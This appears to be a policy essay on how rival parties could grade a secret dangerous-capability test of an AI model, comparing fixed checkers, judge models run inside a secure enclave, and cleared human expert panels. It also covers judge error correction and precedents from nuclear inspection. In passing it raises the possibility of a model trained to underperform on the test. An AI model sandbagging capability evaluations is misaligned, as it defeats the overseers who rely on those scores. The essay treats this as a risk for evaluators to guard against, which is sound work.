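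A kernel also checks a proof only against the theorem statement it is given. No proof checker can determine whether that statement, which is part of the answer key, captures what its author meant.

### Tasks without a short answer

Many dangerous capabilities do not produce answers in these forms. A plan for laboratory work runs to several pages, and two good plans may have few steps in common. Open-ended research does not start from a fixed question. The prompts in the August 2026 pilot had grading criteria but no reference answers.

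In their own audit, Schnabl and colleagues used a small language model to measure how similar summaries were to a reference text, and a trained classifier to check replies for toxicity. Both graders are fixed programs in the sense that their hashes can go into the attestation, so both sides can be certain what ran. But neither side can see why a reply passed by reading millions of learned weights, so these graders lack the transparency that made fixed rules attractive.

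Defenders of fixed rules reply that evaluators can rewrite the test. Instead of asking for a complete plan to purify a protein, evaluators can ask for the volume of a buffer to within 5%, or show a flawed plan and ask which step will ruin the sample. For a research task, they can have the model analyze a dataset and save a file for a program to inspect.

*Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) offers evidence that such programs can be accurate. Human annotators judged one valid and one invalid result for each of 100 scientific tasks, without knowing which was which. The checkers wrongly accepted two of the 100 invalid results and wrongly rejected two of the 100 valid ones, mostly because of numerical tolerances and equivalent shapes expressed in different coordinates or forms. At those error rates, a model with 230 right answers on the 400-question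 test would get about three false passes and five false fails, which nearly cancel out in the total score.

Even if the checkers are accurate, a rewritten question may no longer test the same skill. Multiple choice lets a model recognize an answer it could not have produced, and it rewards guessing. On 400 questions with four options each, a model that knows 187 answers and guesses the rest will score about 240 on average, enough to reach the 60% threshold while knowing less than 47% of the answers. The parties can correct for guessing by raising the threshold or by asking for numbers instead of letters.

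Dividing a long task into short questions also removes the work of connecting the parts. Someone who can answer 20 questions about single steps may be unable to put the steps in order, notice that an early choice has ruled out a later one, or recover when an experiment fails. Arnal and colleagues acknowledge a similar loss in their own test. Human experts wrote the formal statements, so the test measures whether a model can complete a proof, but not whether it can turn informal mathematics into a statement worth proving.

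A short answer also hides the reasoning behind it. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) examined 105 answers to graduate-level science questions that its own procedure had certified. In 25 of them, the final answer matched the key but a language model rejected the reasoning. No human checked the model's verdicts, and a second model disagreed with it on 11 of the 57 answers that both audited. Still, if even half of the 25 rejections were justified, more than a tenth of the matching answers rested on bad reasoning. That may not matter to someone who only wants the answer to a single question, but the errors compound over a long project.

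These losses mostly make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model that fails simple questions about single steps probably can't plan the whole procedure, so a low score on a rewritten test is fairly reassuring if the checker reads the replies correctly and the owner has not trained the model to underperform. A high score is harder to interpret, because the owner of a model that scores above the threshold could fairly object that the model has only answered questions about single steps. To address this objection, the evaluator would have to put some full-length tasks back into the test and use a grader that can handle several pages of prose.

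## Grading by a language model inside the enclave

A language model running inside the enclave can mark several pages of prose without anyone having to read them. The parties load this model, the judge, alongside the model under test. The judge marks each reply using the evaluator's criteria, and only the total leaves the enclave.

Grading by a language model inside the enclave is the only way to mark free text while keeping both the outputs and the answers secret from everyone. Human graders would remember the replies they read. The grading model's weights do not change during grading, and the enclave's memory is lost at shutdown, so no trace of a question or reply remains unless the agreed program wrote one out.

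A judge also makes the grader easier to approve. Both sides can inspect the judge's instructions and the program around it. The rubric enters as encrypted data under the same commitment as the answer key, so the evaluator has no code to redact. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* hides the rubric from grant applicants for a related reason, since applicants who knew it could write for the rubric instead of for scientific merit.

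Judges are also fast enough for jobs that few experts have time to do. In a study of interview analysis, *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3,560 short texts on five measures, while four trained people rated 60 of them.

The judge needs memory, but the two models don't have to run at the same time. The program can ask the secret model all 400 questions, keep the replies in encrypted memory, then unload the secret model and load the judge in its place.

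### One judgment from start to finish

Suppose that one question describes a protein stuck to an ion-exchange column, a tube of material that holds molecules by their electric charge, and asks how to release it. The reference answer is "raise the salt concentration of the buffer". The rubric has two criteria: the reply must recommend raising the salt, and it must not also recommend a change that would undo the effect. The secret model writes two paragraphs and ends by recommending a sodium chloride gradient up to 1 M. The grading then runs as follows:

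1. The program collects the question, the reference answer and the rubric from the evaluator's files, and the reply from the secret model's run.
2. It inserts all four into a fixed template of instructions. Good instructions settle the doubtful cases in advance. Those in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a study of how well models signal uncertainty, accept an unambiguous synonym, reject a reply that offers two candidates ("X or Y") and put refusals in a class of their own.
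3. The judge generates its own reply, typically a few sentences of reasoning and then a decision on each criterion in a fixed format. Here it has to connect "sodium chloride gradient" with "raise the salt", which a comparison of strings would miss.
4. The program parses the judge's reply. If it cannot find a valid decision, it needs a default. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, counts the criterion as not met.
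5. The program converts the decisions into a verdict, in this case a pass if the reply meets both criteria. It adds the verdict to the total and deletes the judge's reasoning, which may quote both sides' secrets.

The default in step 4 favors a model owner who wants a low score. The parties could instead have the program query the judge again and void the test if too many decisions remain unreadable.

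### With and without a reference answer

A judge that has the reference answer only needs to check whether the model's output means the same thing. Without the reference answer, it has to solve the problem itself, and if it can't, it may accept a fluent wrong answer. This is a serious weakness on a test of dangerous skills, because the evaluator will have chosen questions that few people or models can answer.

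Judging without a reference lets the evaluator keep its answer key out of the enclave, prevents mistakes in the key from affecting the verdict, and makes the judge less likely to fail a correct method just because the evaluator did not think of it. But in the 400-question case the evaluator already has the answers and the enclave exists to protect them, so the evaluator has little reason to withhold them from the judge.

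When a judge grades with a rubric but no reference answer, as in the August 2026 pilot, the expertise it needs depends on the criteria. Some criteria need only careful reading, such as "names a salt concentration above 0.5 M". Others, such as "the plan would work", need as much expertise as answering the question. An evaluator can make grading easier by splitting a criterion that needs expertise into several that need only careful reading, but a plan that meets all of them can still fail in the laboratory.

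### Accuracy on short answers

Judges come closest to human graders when answers are short and the judge has the reference answer. In *Why Don't You Know?*, a human annotator marked 50 replies from each model for each of three types of question and agreed with the judge on 98% to 100% of them. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compared GPT-5 as a judge with an exact rule on exam questions with whole-number answers. GPT-5 had the reference answer, and it agreed with the rule on 99.3% of 70,431 replies. It was more lenient than the rule in 351 of the 483 disagreements. At those rates, it would add about one mark to a 400-question test. However, the rule could find a final answer in only 74% of the replies, so the comparison leaves out the replies for which a judge is useful.

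*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a widely used test of 2,500 very hard academic questions, uses this kind of judging. OpenAI's o3-mini compares each final answer with the reference and accepts equivalent forms, such as a fraction for a decimal. The paper justifies this method on the grounds that the questions are precise and have short, closed answers. Its description of the setup gives no rate of agreement between o3-mini and human graders. The organizers also banned open-ended questions and any content related to weapons of mass destruction, so the test provides little evidence of how well a model would grade free-text answers in a dangerous-capability test.

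Some judges do worse even on factual questions. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used GPT-4o as a judge and compared it with two of the study's authors on 235 replies. The two people agreed with each other on 95.7% of the replies, while the judge agreed with one on 90.2% and with the other on 86.0%.

High agreement can also hide errors that mostly go one way. *VisualNeedle* (2026) tests whether models can find small details in crowded images. It grades by exact match first and sends the failures to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has the reference answer. Human graders checked 1,800 results and agreed with 96.4%. But the automatic grader passed 61 answers that the humans failed, and failed only 3 that the humans passed. It therefore reported a score of 47.3%, compared with 44.1% from the humans, a difference of about 13 marks on 400 questions.

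The same judge can be too strict on some questions and too lenient on others. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) compared its judge with human reviewers on three sets of questions. On TriviaQA, a trivia test, the judge was right on 89.8% of replies and slightly too strict. On a multilingual version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, it marked 66.0% of replies correct, while the reviewers marked only 37.9% correct. It accepted almost half of the wrong replies. A fixed program that reads the chosen letter would have avoided many of these mistakes.

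### Accuracy on professional work

Experts disagree about how to grade longer work, so researchers compare a model grader's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with one another. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, established this approach. It grades replies to health questions against criteria written by physicians, and its developers tested whether the grader matched physicians' decisions on each criterion as well as physicians matched one another's.

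The measure is the macro F1 score. For "met" decisions, F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts the criteria that both the grader and the physician marked met, FP those that only the grader marked met, and FN those that only the physician marked met. The macro F1 is the average of this score and the F1 calculated the same way for "not met" decisions. *LiveMedBench* (2026), which follows HealthBench's protocol, explains that plain accuracy can mislead when one decision is much more common. If 90% of criteria are not met, a grader that always answers "not met" is 90% accurate, but its macro F1 is below 0.5.

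*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, tested several graders on 52 cases that overlap with HealthBench's public validation data. In English, the graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 against the physicians, who scored 0.728 against one another. For the Japanese version, two physicians marked the same 911 items and agreed on 75.6%. So a grader can come close to a typical physician and still leave much room for dispute about the total score.

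The two parties could copy the validation design in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026). Three chief physicians who had no part in writing the rubrics marked replies to 159 questions, three for each of 53 conditions. They could not see the automatic grader's decisions or one another's, and their majority vote became the reference. The benchmark's developers would accept the grader if its macro F1 was at least the lower quartile of the three physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included their average.

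Some recent language-model judges have passed comparisons with human graders. In *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026), a test of assistants that serve groups of people, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the majority of three annotators on 88.9% of pass-or-fail verdicts, while the annotators agreed with one another on 86.3%. *CheckerBench* (2026) tests agents that write programs to scan code for security flaws. It compared Claude Opus 5 with the majority of three people on 400 decisions about whether to accept a submission. Claude accepted 267 of the 281 that the people accepted and 18 of the 119 that they rejected.

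Other judges are too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested a judge that graded answers to legal questions against the official answers. Going by human raters' marks, the judge wrongly failed 10.8% of all answers and wrongly passed 0.9%. Many of the wrongly failed answers fitted the facts but left out details.

The marking scale can cause errors too. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared automatic grading with a human grader on 1,000 proofs and found 45 false passes and 76 false fails. In 32 of the 45 false passes, the human had given 4 or 5 points out of 7. The automatic judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, and 6 counted as a pass, so they could easily round a nearly complete proof up to a pass. A stronger model then regraded 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing the earlier grades and agreed with the automatic judges on 45% of them.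 The paper treats this only as a hint that some of the disputes had no clear answer.

*RECITE* (2026) found a similar effect in clinical trials. Ten experts and GPT-4o rated whether versions of a trial's entry criteria were equivalent. On a scale from 0 to 4, the judge agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.69. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. On yes-or-no ratings, kappa fell to 0.29. Part of the gap arises because the first figure gives credit for near misses, which a pass-or-fail test does not.

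### Accuracy on open interpretation

The weakest results for grading by a language model come from tasks with no single right answer. Han and colleagues took 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers and had five models write one sentence on what the speaker meant in each. Three people rated each of 60 sampled sentences. The language model judge's ranking of the five models had a correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking, which could easily have arisen by chance with so few models.

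The judge and the human raters sometimes disagreed widely. When an interviewer exclaimed "oh my god, that's a lot", one model described the interviewer as astonished. The raters gave this sentence 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it 2 because the excerpt never stated the astonishment. A thin summary that stayed close to an excerpt's topic received 2.22 from the raters and 5 from the judge. Han and colleagues recommend using judges to weed out poor models and leaving the finer comparisons to people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and a newer judge might do better. Individual human raters were also inconsistent, and only the average of three ratings was reliable.

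### How judge errors move a score

Two error rates are enough to predict the score that a judge will produce. Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. Let p be the true share of right answers. The judge passes p × sensitivity of all answers correctly. Wrong answers make up 1 − p of the test, and it passes 1 − specificity of those by mistake. Adding the two gives:

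observed = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose the secret model gets 232 of the 400 questions right, a true score of 58%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.90. The judge passes about 225 of the 232 right answers and 17 of the 168 wrong ones, so its verdict is correct on 94% of the answers. But the model's measured score is 242 marks, or 60.5%, so it faces the restrictions.

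For a judge with these error rates, false passes and false fails cancel only when the true score is about 77%. The measured score is too high below that point, because there are enough wrong answers for false passes to outnumber false fails, and too low above it.

Solving the equation for p corrects the score:

p = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures above, this is 0.505 / 0.87, or 58%. According to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The grading program could apply the formula inside the enclave before releasing the score. The parties could instead leave the score alone and raise the pass mark. Since this judge would score a true 60% as 62.2%, they would apply the restrictions at 249 marks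 or more instead of 240.

Four of the comparisons above allow an estimate of both error rates, with the human verdicts taken as the truth. The last column applies each pair of rates to a model with 232 right answers:

| Source | Work marked | Sensitivity | Specificity | Marks out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VisualNeedle* | Short answers about images | 0.996 | 0.94 | 241 |
| *CheckerBench* | Security programs | 0.95 | 0.85 | 246 |
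| *Beyond Case Law* | Legal answers | 0.85 | 0.97 | 203 |
| *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* | Multilingual multiple choice | 0.97 | 0.53 | 304 |

Three of the four judges would put the model over the threshold of 240. With the strict judge's error rates, a stronger model with 272 right answers (68%) would score about 59%, so it would fall below the threshold and would not be restricted.

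### What the correction needs

The formula depends on accurate estimates of the judge's error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate them from a calibration set of answers marked by both humans and the judge. The calibration set may contain a different share of right answers from the real test, but the judge must be as likely to mark a right answer wrong in one as in the other, and as likely to mark a wrong answer right.

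*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this assumption can fail. Fiedler tested two judges on answers that two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, gave to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Each judge's quality was measured as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that ignores the answer. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when it marked Qwen's answers and 0.09 when it marked Gemma's.

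Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen in biology, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates made the result worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind. The correction divides by the judge's quality score, so a small score magnifies any mismatch in the error rates.

Another method, PPI++, starts from human marks on the tested model's own answers and uses the judge only to refine them. In Fiedler's test, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points, roughly three times the true gap. Fiedler advises weakening the claim in such cases, but the parties can't do that when a signed agreement sets a threshold.

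Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, treat a judge's reliability as varying from text to text. They train small programs to predict which of ten judges will agree with human experts on a given text, based on features such as length and vocabulary, and then average the scores of the judges most likely to agree. This matched expert rankings better than any single judge or fixed panel. In an enclave, however, the method would require approving and loading all ten judges and the programs that choose among them, and training those programs still requires expert marks on similar texts.

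For the 400-question test, the best calibration set would be the secret model's own replies to questions of the same kind and difficulty, marked by experts. But the owner would then have to show those experts some of the replies that the judge was meant to keep private. Replies from a public model would avoid this but carry the risk that Fiedler describes. Each side also has an interest in which replies are used, because replies that make the judge look lenient lead to a larger deduction, which helps an owner who wants a low score, while replies that make it look strict help the evaluator. The parties should therefore let a program pick the replies at random, under rules they agree on before the test.

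The calibration set must also be large. Suppose experts mark 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and the judge's error rates on them match the example above. Lee and colleagues' formula then gives a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 65% around the corrected score of 58%. About half of the variance comes from treating the 400 questions as a sample of all the questions the evaluator might have asked. Even if the agreement covers only these 400 questions, the judge's errors and the small calibration set leave an uncertainty of about 4.5 percentage points either way. The correction removes the judge's known bias, but the corrected score is too uncertain to show whether a model near the threshold is above or below it.

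### Judging only the final answer

The judge grades text from a party with a stake in the verdict, and the wording can sway the judge in ways unrelated to whether the answer is right. The usual defence is to show the judge less of the text. The test instructions include a request that the model end with a short final answer in a fixed place. The program extracts that answer, rejects it if it exceeds an agreed length, and gives the judge only the answer, the question and the reference answer.

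Existing benchmarks do part of this. *Humanity's Last Exam* has models write their reasoning and then a separate final answer. *VisualNeedle* tries an exact match and calls the judge only if that fails, but the judge then receives the full reply as well as the extracted answer.

As with fixed rules, a program that extracts the final answer will fail to find one in some replies. Restricting the end of the reply to a set format, as with multiple choice, would prevent most of these failures. Unlike a fixed rule, the judge could still recognize that "50%" and "one half" are the same answer.

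A long output, such as an experimental plan, has no final answer to extract. The evaluator can replace the free-form plan with a form that has a field for each criterion, such as the buffer, the volume and the temperature, and have the judge mark each field separately. This limits how much one passage can influence the rest of the marking. But separate fields, like separate short questions, do not test whether the steps of a plan fit together.

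## Grading by cleared human experts

Cleared experts are specialists whom a government has vetted and allowed to see secret material. The main reason to have them grade the replies is that a specialist who has done laboratory work can read an experimental plan from start to finish and judge whether its steps fit together.

People can also recognize a right answer that the rubric's author did not foresee. *JHealthBench-L* includes a case of acute chest pain that came from Brazil. The machine-translated rubric gave points for telling the user to call Brazil's emergency numbers, so none of 54 replies from 18 models earned them, although most told the user to dial 119, which is correct in Japan. Under a version of the rubric that Japanese physicians had checked, 48 of the 54 replies earned the points. The automatic grader followed the rubric both times, but a physician in Tokyo would have recognized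 that 119 was correct.

Human graders can explain their verdicts. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to compare work by AI models with work by human experts on tasks from 44 occupations, and to justify each choice in detail. The justifications showed that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they did not follow instructions. In the 400-question case, such explanations could not leave the room, but the parties could store them under seal for a possible appeal. A judge model can also write explanations, but nobody can call it to a hearing or punish it for a dishonest explanation.

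Human graders matter most to a government that doesn't trust the other side's software. It can send its own official, question that person afterwards and know who gave the verdict. The official would also notice if the replies had nothing to do with the questions, which a score alone would not show. But the enclave is still needed to run the secret model. If a state believes the other side has broken the enclave's chip, a human panel gives it more reliable verdicts but no better protection for its secrets.

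### Who grades, and in what room

The parties could staff the panel in several ways. Each side could nominate its own experts and refuse any the other side proposes. The experts could work in pairs, one from each side, who read the same transcript and try to agree on a verdict. Or both sides could accept graders from a third country.

In the 400-question case, experts from the owner's side would tend to fail doubtful answers and experts from the evaluator's side would tend to pass them. The two physicians who marked the same items for *JHealthBench-L* had no stake in the result and still disagreed on 24.4% of them. At that rate, a pair with one expert from each side would split on about 98 of the 400 answers. Suppose that both experts pass 190 answers. The model scores 47.5% if splits count as fails and 72% if they count as passes, so the rule for splits alone decides whether the restrictions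 apply.

A tie-breaker whom both sides trust solves this. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* used a similar rule when it compared each of its three physicians with a reference verdict. If the other two physicians agreed, their verdict was the reference, and if they disagreed, a fourth physician decided. The parties could likewise have mixed pairs grade all 400 answers and a third-country expert decide any answers on which a pair disagrees.

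Graders from a third country have less reason to favor either side, but few countries are neutral between great powers, and some subjects rule out graders from most countries. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognized nuclear-weapon states promise not to help other countries build nuclear weapons. Letting a grader from a country without such weapons read the answer key to a test on weapon design might break that promise.

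Under Harack and colleagues' rule of one bit per judgment, a session on the 400-question test could run as follows:

1. Guards from both sides search the graders on the way in and out. Phones, watches and paper stay outside.
2. A terminal in the room proves to the enclave which software it runs, and the enclave sends it one encrypted transcript at a time.
3. A program chooses at random who reads which transcript.
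4. The grader reads the question, the reference answer, the rubric and the reply, then presses pass or fail.
5. The verdict goes back to the enclave, which adds up the marks and releases only the score. The terminal deletes the transcript.

The terminal shows both sides' secrets in plain text, so the room needs protection from hidden cameras and equipment that can pick up the screen's emissions.

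The parties would also have to test the graders' competence. *GDPval* required experts to have at least four years in their occupation and to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Fewer than 10% of applicants got to contribute tasks to the full set. A security clearance adds an investigation of each grader's history and contacts, and in a dispute between rivals each side would want to run its own.

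Hiding the model's identity from the graders is difficult. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files, but they warn that experts may still have recognized OpenAI's models by their dashes, Claude by its first-person phrasing and Grok because it occasionally named itself. In the 400-question case there is only one model, so every grader knows which model wrote the replies. The parties could mix in replies from other models, but the graders would then have more to read.

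### What nuclear inspectors may see

States have long been able to refuse individual inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under its standard agreement, the agency sends the state each proposed inspector's name, nationality and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to accept or object. The state can also withdraw its consent later. In either case, the agency must propose someone else after a refusal, and if repeated refusals impede inspections, the matter goes to the agency's board. Under the stricter protocol that the agency introduced in 1997, a state is taken to consent if it does not object within three months.

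Iran has shown how a state can abuse its right to refuse inspectors. It barred 38 of them in January 2007, shortly after the UN Security Council imposed sanctions. In September 2023 it withdrew consent for several more, and Rafael Grossi, the director general of the IAEA, said this removed about a third of the most experienced inspectors assigned to the country. Iran's safeguards agreement allowed this, although Grossi condemned it. A model owner with an unlimited veto could refuse every grader who knew the subject well. A better rule would give each side a fixed number of refusals, or have both sides approve a large pool in advance and let a program draw the panel from it.

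To protect warhead designs, governments went further and tried to keep inspectors from seeing the evidence at all. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a way to place plutonium from dismantled weapons under inspection, in a project called the Trilateral Initiative. Their solution was an information barrier, in which instruments measure the radiation from a closed container and a computer checks the readings against agreed thresholds, for example to confirm that the container holds more than a set mass of weapons-grade plutonium. The inspectors see only a green or red light.

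The technical work got as far as prototypes, but neither country ever placed its material under the system. One difficulty was that the host had to be certain the machine would not leak the measurements, while the inspectors had to be certain the host had not rigged it to show green.

Britain and Norway began working on the problem in 2007 and built an information barrier together. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, Norway played the nuclear-armed state and Britain played the inspector, with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. Designing the device together let both sides understand it, but the inspectors still had to be sure that nobody had altered the copy in use. Their solution was to make several identical copies, so that the inspectors could pick some at random to take apart and leave others for the measurement.

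These projects are partly evidence against using a human panel. Governments with decades of practice in guarding secrets chose to have a machine make the judgment and show people only an indicator light. They could do this because they had reduced the question to a few physical thresholds, much as a fixed program reduces an answer to a letter or a number. Nobody has found comparable thresholds for judging a three-page plan written in prose.

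### Government experts and a company's model

The closest precedent in AI is testing by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains U.S. nuclear weapons. In 2024 its experts began testing Anthropic's Claude in a top-secret environment to find out whether the model could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic supplied the model, and the agency kept its questions and detailed findings to itself.

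Anthropic needed some of the results in order to act on them, so the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a level of secrecy that the company's safety staff could read. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that detects dangerous nuclear conversations. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had caught 94.8% of the weapons-related queries in a set of artificial conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones. In real use, it flagged harmless conversations when events in the Middle East led users to ask about nuclear weapons in the news.

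The collaboration shows that cleared experts can test a commercial model without handing their questions to its owner. It is weaker evidence on grading, because the public accounts do not say how the experts marked individual replies or how often they agreed. The tested model was on general sale, and the testers worked for the company's own government. Under the same arrangement, a rival state would have to let foreign officials read the replies of a model it had never released.

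### How often experts agree

Patwardhan and colleagues found that two professionals who compared the same pair of outputs agreed 71% of the time, with half credit given when one called a tie and the other preferred one side. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written reports. Any two of them agreed on 71.4% of the pairs, and all three agreed on 57.8%. Kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was 0.43 overall, 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts.

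Graders in both studies judged which of two texts was better, while graders in the 400-question test judge whether one answer is right, which is easier when the answer is short. In the study of warm language models, the two people who marked factual replies agreed on nearly all of them. Long answers are harder to grade even with a shared rubric, and without one the scores can be very unreliable. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), annotators wrote their own rubrics from the same case and solution materials. The rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and two annotators' rubrics for the same case differed by an average of 3.6 criteria. On one case, the annotators' scores for the same response ranged from 0% to 100%. The panel should therefore use the evaluator's rubric and practice on replies from a public model until all the graders apply it the same way.

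Agreement also says something about accuracy. Let q be the chance that one grader gives the right verdict, and assume that graders err independently and equally often in both directions. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

At the 75.6% of *JHealthBench-L*, q is about 0.86. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

majority accuracy = q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

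This gives about 0.945. If the secret model has 248 right answers (62%) and should face restrictions, a single grader would give it about 234 marks on average, which is below the line, and a majority of three would give it about 243, so the third opinion is worth paying for. The calculation is optimistic, though, because experts who trained in the same tradition share blind spots, and experts from rival states may split along national lines.

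A single expert may be no more accurate than a good judge model when the grading criteria are already written down. In *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians graded answers, and a final review settled their disagreements to produce a reference set. Against that set, the physicians had balanced F1 scores of 0.858 and 0.898, while nine automatic graders scored between 0.795 and 0.851. The physicians' lead is small, and their own verdicts had helped to form the reference. Experts are supposed to be better at recognizing answers that the rubric does not cover, but comparisons like this one test that ability less well.

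Human graders also disagree more as models improve. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement on outputs from the weakest models, which graders could easily tell from human work. When they showed other experts a sample of the GPT-5 outputs that had lost to a human's, about 23% of the ratings put the model's work ahead. A test with a 60% threshold is most contentious for a model that scores near 60%, and that model will probably produce many answers that are hard to mark.

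### What 300 hours would cost

If three graders read each of the 400 answers and spend 15 minutes on each reading, the panel needs 300 hours. Six graders would have 50 hours each, a little over eight days at six hours of reading a day.

Patwardhan and colleagues recorded that their professionals took an average of 109 minutes to assess a piece of work. That cost $86 at median wages, or about $47 an hour. At that rate the 300 hours cost about $14,000, though they note that median wages probably understate what such experienced people charge. The 300 hours allow fifteen minutes per assessment, which suits a reply of a paragraph or two. If the answers were long plans that took 109 minutes each, the panel would need 2,180 hours and cost about $103,000.

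Either sum is small for a government or a frontier developer. Qualified graders are harder to find than the money, because each one has to know the subject, hold a clearance and be acceptable to the other side. The grading also has to be repeated for every new model, so a developer that releases one every few months could keep a panel busy for much of the year. The graders usually have other work that their governments consider urgent.

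### What graders remember

Harack (2026) makes the main case against human graders in *AI Verification*, an article for the national-security site Lawfare. Inspectors take in much of their surroundings and can recall it later. Programmers can design code to keep and transmit only what the task requires, and all parties can inspect it "down to the byte", but no one can offer the same guarantee about a person.

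The contrast with human experts is weaker for a judge model, because nobody can tell whether it is fair by inspecting its weights. A determined state may also be able to break into the enclave, but using a panel adds another risk because the secrets pass through both the panel and the hardware.

The arrangements differ in how much harm graders could do with what they remember. In a mixed pair, the evaluator's expert learns the model's replies and the owner's expert learns the answer key, which the enclave was meant to prevent. A third-country grader learns both but reports to neither side. Secrecy oaths and the threat of prison deter some leaks, but they are less effective when the grader's own government wants the information.

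Dividing the work limits what each grader sees. With 30 graders, each would read 40 of the 400 transcripts, which takes ten hours. No one could reconstruct the test, and a single leak would spoil at most a tenth of the questions. But three people would still read each transcript, and the parties would have to vet 30 people instead of six. Splitting works well when the value lies in the whole collection, as with an answer key that the evaluator wants to reuse, but it doesn't help when a single output contains a working attack. Dividing each transcript by grading criterion would hide more, but then no grader would read the whole plan, which was the reason for using people.

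The other option is to have two different judge models grade every answer inside the enclave and send the panel only the answers on which they disagree. The two automatic graders in *JHealthBench-L* agreed on 86.0% of items. At that rate, the panel would receive 56 of the 400 answers, and three readings of each would take 42 hours, compared with 300 hours for the full set.

Often the panel would not have to meet. If both judges pass the same 240 or more answers, the model reaches the threshold whatever the experts decide. If both pass fewer than 184, even 56 extra marks would leave it below 240. The experts matter only when the number of agreed passes is between 184 and 239. Calling them in reveals that the count is in this range, a small leak that the parties can accept in advance.

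Sending the panel only the transcripts on which two judge models disagree would be a sensible default for a test whose replies a judge model can mostly handle. But both judges may mark the same correct answer wrong because it uses a method that neither the rubric nor their training covers. Since they agree, the answer never reaches a person, even though the parties wanted people to grade answers of this kind. Having the panel also review a random sample of the transcripts on which the judges agree would catch some of these cases.

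### No shared testing between the United States and China

The United States and China are the rivals with the most obvious use for such a panel. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with talks to follow in November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. By late November, neither government had announced a joint test, an exchange of test questions or a common panel of graders.

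The closest thing to it is a statement of intent. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States had established the dialogue and expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. Each side can describe its methods without showing the other a model or a question.

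Later that month Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen that people must take part in any major military decision that uses AI. This principle could be cited in favor of human graders, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

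Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought that the two countries might set up a system to notify each other of incidents, but did not expect them to discuss technological cooperation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work from existing AI safety institutions. Such staff would be obvious candidates for a grading panel. Triolo thought that even the incident channel would last only if both sides protected sensitive information well, and an incident report reveals much less than a transcript from a secret model.

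## Whether a judge model favors one party

If the 400-question test asks for long written answers, a judge model would probably do most of the marking, because no panel of cleared experts from rival states exists yet. The two sides would then have to agree on a judge. Most of the strong candidates come from companies that build competing models, and one of those companies may own the secret model.

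A judge model may overrate its own outputs (self-preference) or those of related models, such as an older or smaller model from the same developer (family bias). Family bias is the greater concern in an enclave because the judge would rarely be the secret model itself, although researchers have studied self-preference more.

Neither term applies when a judge scores its own model family higher only because that family's answers are better. If a judge passes 70% of the answers from its own family and 50% of the answers from another, its own family may just be right more often. Much of the research on the subject aims to separate bias from a real difference in quality.

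### Telling bias from a better answer

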